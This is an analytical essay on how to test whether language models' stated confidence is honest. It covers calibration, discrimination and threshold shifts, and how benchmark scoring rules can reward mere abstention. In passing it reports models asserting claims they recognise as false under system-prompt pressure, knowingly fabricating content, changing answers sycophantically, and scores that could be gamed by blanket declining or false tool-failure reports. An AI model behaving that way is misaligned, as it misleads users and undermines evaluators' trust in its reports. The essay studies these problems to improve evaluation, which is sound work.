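An evaluator who calls a confidence report honest may mean that it matches the facts, matches the model's evidence, or stays the same when only social pressure changes. A report can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a model has learned a popular misconception and states 95% confidence in it, the report matches the model's evidence but not the facts. If the model guesses correctly and states 95%, the report matches the facts but overstates the evidence. If the model drops from 95% to 60% because the user sounds annoyed, the report fails the third standard, regardless of which number is closer to the truth.

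Each standard needs a different test. To test calibration and discrimination, an evaluator compares the model's reports with the facts. To test whether reports match the model's evidence, the evaluator needs a separate measurement of that evidence, for example from token probabilities or activations. To test steadiness, the evaluator asks about the same answer under different social conditions, which works even if nobody knows which answers are right.

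However, "the model's evidence" may not be a single quantity. In the four models tested in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence and rescaled token-probability confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other. A report could match one signal but not the other, so an evaluator has to specify which signal they are comparing it with.

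### What each outcome implies

Suppose that an evaluator adds a request for caution to the prompt and keeps the answers fixed.

If only the threshold moves, the fall in confident errors is a change of policy, and the model withholds right answers as a result (180 in the 1,000-answer example). Calibration improves if the model was overconfident before and gets worse if it wasn't, but the reports are no better for choosing which answers to check. Whether they match the model's evidence depends on the kind of report. A given body of evidence supports one probability, so if the model writes 90% under one prompt and 70% under the other, at least one number doesn't match the evidence. The word "confident" has no such fixed meaning, so the model may be using it fairly under both prompts. If the prompts differ only in tone, the model is also inconsistent.

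If discrimination rises under a new prompt, the original prompt may have failed to elicit information that the model could report, in which case the original reports matched its evidence poorly. Or the new prompt may have created information by making the model think more, in which case the original reports could have been faithful to weaker evidence. Forbidding any reasoning before the rating helps to distinguish these cases, because any gain that remains can't come from extra written reasoning. In both cases, the model would score worse on a test that only measures whether reports stay the same across prompts, even though its reports improved.

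If discrimination falls, the prompt has made the reports less informative, and recalibration cannot restore the lost ordering. The model may still seem more honest because it makes fewer confident errors. In the earlier example of a loss, confident errors fell to 160 and confident right answers fell to 360. A threshold shift on the original ROC curve could have reduced confident errors to the same level while keeping about 470 confident right answers. The prompt may have disturbed the model's evidence, or the reports may have stopped reflecting it. The reports match the model's evidence less well than before only in the second case.

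When the threshold and discrimination both change, the evaluator can separate their effects by comparing prompts at the same number of errors. The earlier example of a real gain is a mixed case, since c rose along with d′. With a stricter threshold alone, the model would have lost 180 right answers. Better discrimination preserved 120 of them, and the stricter threshold accounts for the loss of the other 60.

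### Is a report that moves with tone dishonest?

On one view, a movable threshold is ordinary pragmatics, in which speakers adjust what they say to the situation. People speak more guardedly in court than at dinner, and we don't usually conclude that they were lying at dinner. *Represented but misread* gives this view some support from type-1 judgments, where the paper treats the criterion as a property of the model and the prompt together.

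The comparison with court fits words such as "sure" and decisions about whether to answer well. It fits percentages less well, because "90%" means nine times in ten both in court and outside it. Listeners in court also know they are in court, whereas a user who can't see a developer's hidden instructions doesn't know which convention the model is following.

Even when the context justifies a shift, the model may shift by the wrong amount. In *Represented but misread*, some prompts stated how common each kind of text was. By the paper's benchmark, this information should have moved the models' log-odds by about 2.75 nats (the natural unit of log-odds). The post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B moved by 10.65 nats with one wording and 5.61 with another. If wording can nearly double a shift that has a correct size, there is little reason to trust the size of a shift caused by tone, which has no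 correct size.

An opposing view is that a report that changes with tone was never a sincere estimate. The evidence for the answer hasn't changed, so a speaker reporting that evidence would repeat the same number. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could happen. A model sensitive to framing may endorse whatever policy the prompt presents, so its self-report reflects the prompt rather than a stable property of the model.

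They also tested how well self-reports predict behaviour on four tasks, one of which concerned honesty. Eleven models filled in a questionnaire about their attitude to stating calibrated confidence. The models also answered factual questions and rated their confidence in each answer, then reviewed the answer and rated their confidence again. The researchers scored this behaviour by the Brier score and by the change between the two ratings. They repeated everything for each model under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, and correlated attitude with behaviour within each model.

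| Conditions | Honesty task | Sycophancy task |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and task in the same conversation | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Separate conversations | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Separate conversations, with personas | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The sycophancy task measured how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing someone disagree. The questionnaire predicted this behaviour only when both were in the same conversation, much as a sceptic would expect. On the honesty task, most of the correlation remained when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation. Giving the models personas generally made their self-reports more consistent but weakened the link between those reports and honest behaviour.

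The averages hide large differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −0.73 on the honesty task in the same conversation, so a more favourable attitude went with worse behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues call the honesty result provisional because the design didn't allow one of their main checks. Another problem is that the Brier score improves when an overconfident model just reports lower confidence, so the questionnaire may predict a model's general level of confidence without predicting how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Correlating attitude separately with AUROC and with c would show which of these it predicts.

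The charge of insincerity has some force against the level of the numbers, but it goes too far if it dismisses the reports altogether. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy on carpet still shows which of two people weighs more. After a pure shift, the answers likewise keep their order, so the reports must depend on evidence as well as on tone. The charge is more damaging when tone changes the order, or when the reports hardly vary at all. (According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, stated confidence failed a validity screen in all seven frontier models tested.)

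The argument that nobody can infer honesty without evidence of what a model represents is mostly right for claims about whether reports match the model's evidence, since a higher threshold and a uniform drop in evidence produce the same reports. Probes can help, though they may detect information the model doesn't use. But an evaluator can compare reports with the facts, or test whether they are stable, without access to the model's internals. Behaviour can sometimes reveal a mismatch with the evidence too. If AUROC rises for the same answers, without extra reasoning or new facts in the prompt, the original reports probably left out information the model could have reported.

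### How a scoring rule can reward a shift alone

Many factuality benchmarks let a model decline to answer and then combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a net score:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Abstentions and partially correct answers count as zero. The paper also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer.

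*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a harsher scoring rule for systems that search a set of documents before answering. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and an abstention earns 0. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%, compared with 50% for the Omniscience Index.

We can compare the rules on the 1,000 answers rated from 1 to 4 by supposing that the model declines whenever its rating is below a cutoff. The first five rows of the table lie on a single ROC curve. The last two are the earlier examples of a real gain and a loss, with unconfident answers counted as abstentions. Both scores are per 100 questions.

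| Answers given | Right | Wrong | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 4 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 400 | 20 | −100 | 100% |
| Rated 2 or higher (neutral prompt) | 540 | 240 | 30 | −42 | 52% |
| Rated 3 or higher (pure shift) | 360 | 88 | 27 | 1 | 14% |
| Rated 4 | 180 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 3% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Real gain in discrimination | 480 | 88 | 39 | 13 | 17% |
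| Loss of discrimination | 360 | 160 | 20 | −28 | 25% |

The pure shift lowers the model's score by 3 points under the milder rule and raises it by 43 under the harsher one, with no change in discrimination. The shift drops 332 answers, 54% of which are right. That accuracy is just above the 50% break-even point for answering under the milder rule and far below the 80% break-even point under the harsher one.

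With a penalty of 4 points per error, even the loss of discrimination looks like progress, because the score rises from −42 to −28. The hallucination rate is also misleading. A model that declines every question gets the best possible rate, and the pure shift gets a better rate (14%) than the real gain (17%), although both have 88 errors and the real gain has 120 more right answers. The real gain's rate is higher because right answers are left out of the denominator.

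These scores can still be right for choosing a product. If an error costs a company four times as much as a right answer earns, the company should prefer a strict threshold. But *Why RAGs Hallucinate* doesn't tell the systems how it will score them, because it aims to measure their abstention behaviour as shipped. A system that ranks its answers well but has a lenient default will do badly, and its developer might fix this with a cutoff.

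Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining push the threshold the other way. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds this in MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag (a test of commonsense sentence completion) and HumanEval (a programming test). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues for rescoring the established benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. Rescoring would remove the reward for guessing, but a model could gain much of the benefit by declining more often, without getting better at recognizing its errors.

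### What current benchmarks and system cards report

AA-Omniscience originally had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident and told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Each model's score comes from one prompt and one pass through the questions. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, although no real model came close to declining every question.

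Scores have since risen a great deal. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or gets partly right the other 9%, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%, the third lowest on the leaderboard. In an earlier snapshot from Artificial Analysis, a model of about 1 billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. Models this small probably know few of the answers, so they can only reach such rates by declining nearly everything they don't know.

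We can't tell from the published figures how well Fable 5.2 recognizes its errors, because nobody knows what it would have answered on the questions it declined. The calculations here count the remaining 9% as abstentions. If the model would have got one of those nine percentage points right, its hit rate is 79/80, its false-alarm rate is 12/20 and d′ is about 2.0. If it would have got five of them right, d′ is about 0.9. Asking the declined questions again and requiring an answer would largely settle this.

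Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the error bars. It declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

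A more lenient threshold would produce that pattern, but so would a model that knows more and also guesses more. The nearly unchanged net score helps little in distinguishing these explanations, because a net score changes slowly near its best threshold. In the table above, lowering the cutoff from 3 to 2 nearly triples the wrong answers, from 88 to 240, but changes the score by only 3 points. Anthropic publishes the breakdown into right, wrong and declined, so readers can at least see the change in behaviour.

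The card covers honesty under pressure separately, with a test called MASK. The test first elicits what the model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when a user or a system prompt pushes it to. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traces the drop to system prompts that ask for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model often recognizes in its reasoning that the claim is false, but complies because it judges the request to be low-harm. This looks like a change in what the model is willing to assert, not in what it believes. But MASK doesn't measure how sure the model is, so it can't show whether pressure moves a confidence threshold.

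Anthropic also looked for the internal evidence that sceptics of purely behavioural tests want. It used a tool that turns a model's activations into verbal descriptions, and found cases of what it calls "fabrication awareness", in which the model made something up while representing it internally as fabricated, so its output conflicted with its own evidence. But monitoring had already flagged these transcripts, and most came from an early version of the model, so we can't tell from them how common this is or whether changing the prompt affects it.

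Too much caution can also count as dishonesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, includes a standard against vague or heavily hedged answers given to avoid controversy. A net score can't be used to detect excessive caution, because it counts an abstention the same way whether the withheld answer was right or wrong.

The hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. It measures how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user reported. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. A model could achieve this by knowing more, checking its claims or making fewer of them. The hallucination section has no figures for abstention or confidence, so readers can't tell these explanations apart.

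One of OpenAI's deception tests has a similar gap. The model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the test counts how often the final message fails to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra. However, a model that reported an unavailable search tool in every message, even when the tool worked, would get a perfect score. Running the same tasks with a working tool and counting false reports that it is unavailable would provide the missing error rate.

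### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should first name the kind of honesty it tests. To support a claim that one prompt or model is more honest than another, it should then report the following:

- **Results from several prompts.** As Ghosh and colleagues note, most benchmarks of stated confidence use a single template and so assume that wording doesn't matter. The prompts should include a neutral paraphrase. Some wordings also produce replies without a readable number. Karmakar and Chatterjee leave a prompt out of their averages if fewer than 80% of its confidence reports are readable, and an evaluation should publish that share for every prompt.

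- **The full distribution of ratings, separately for right and wrong answers.** A small table of counts is enough. From it, a reader can draw the ROC curve, see whether the ratings pile up at one value and apply whatever penalty for errors suits their own use.

- **AUROC and c, both with intervals.** In their work on tool use, Dong and colleagues pair d′ and c with second estimates of the same two quantities, taken from how a model's rate of "yes" answers changes with the strength of the evidence. The evaluation should also state the cutoff used to calculate c, since c has no meaning without one.

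- **A comparison on fixed answers, next to the result for the whole system.** *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports both kinds of score. Its end-to-end score grades the replies each policy actually produced, while its decision-only scores hold the answers constant and grade only the choice to answer or abstain.

- **The number of right answers withheld.** *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) has a workable method. It counts an abstention as needless only if the same model answered that question correctly under a baseline prompt, which avoids penalizing the model for declining questions it couldn't have answered.

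- **The rule for what counts as an abstention.** This can matter more than it seems. For one model in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, an end-to-end score and a decision-only score differed by 0.309, and 0.273 of that came from how the grader classified replies as abstentions.

For the pure shift in the 1,000-answer example, such a report might state that the cautious prompt raised c by 1.03 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.16), changed AUROC by 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.04), and reduced confident errors by 152 and confident right answers by 180. These intervals treat the two sets of ratings as independent and assume a finely graded scale. If the evaluator had set a margin of 0.02 in AUROC beforehand, the correct conclusion would be that the threshold moved, but the test was too small to show whether discrimination stayed the same.
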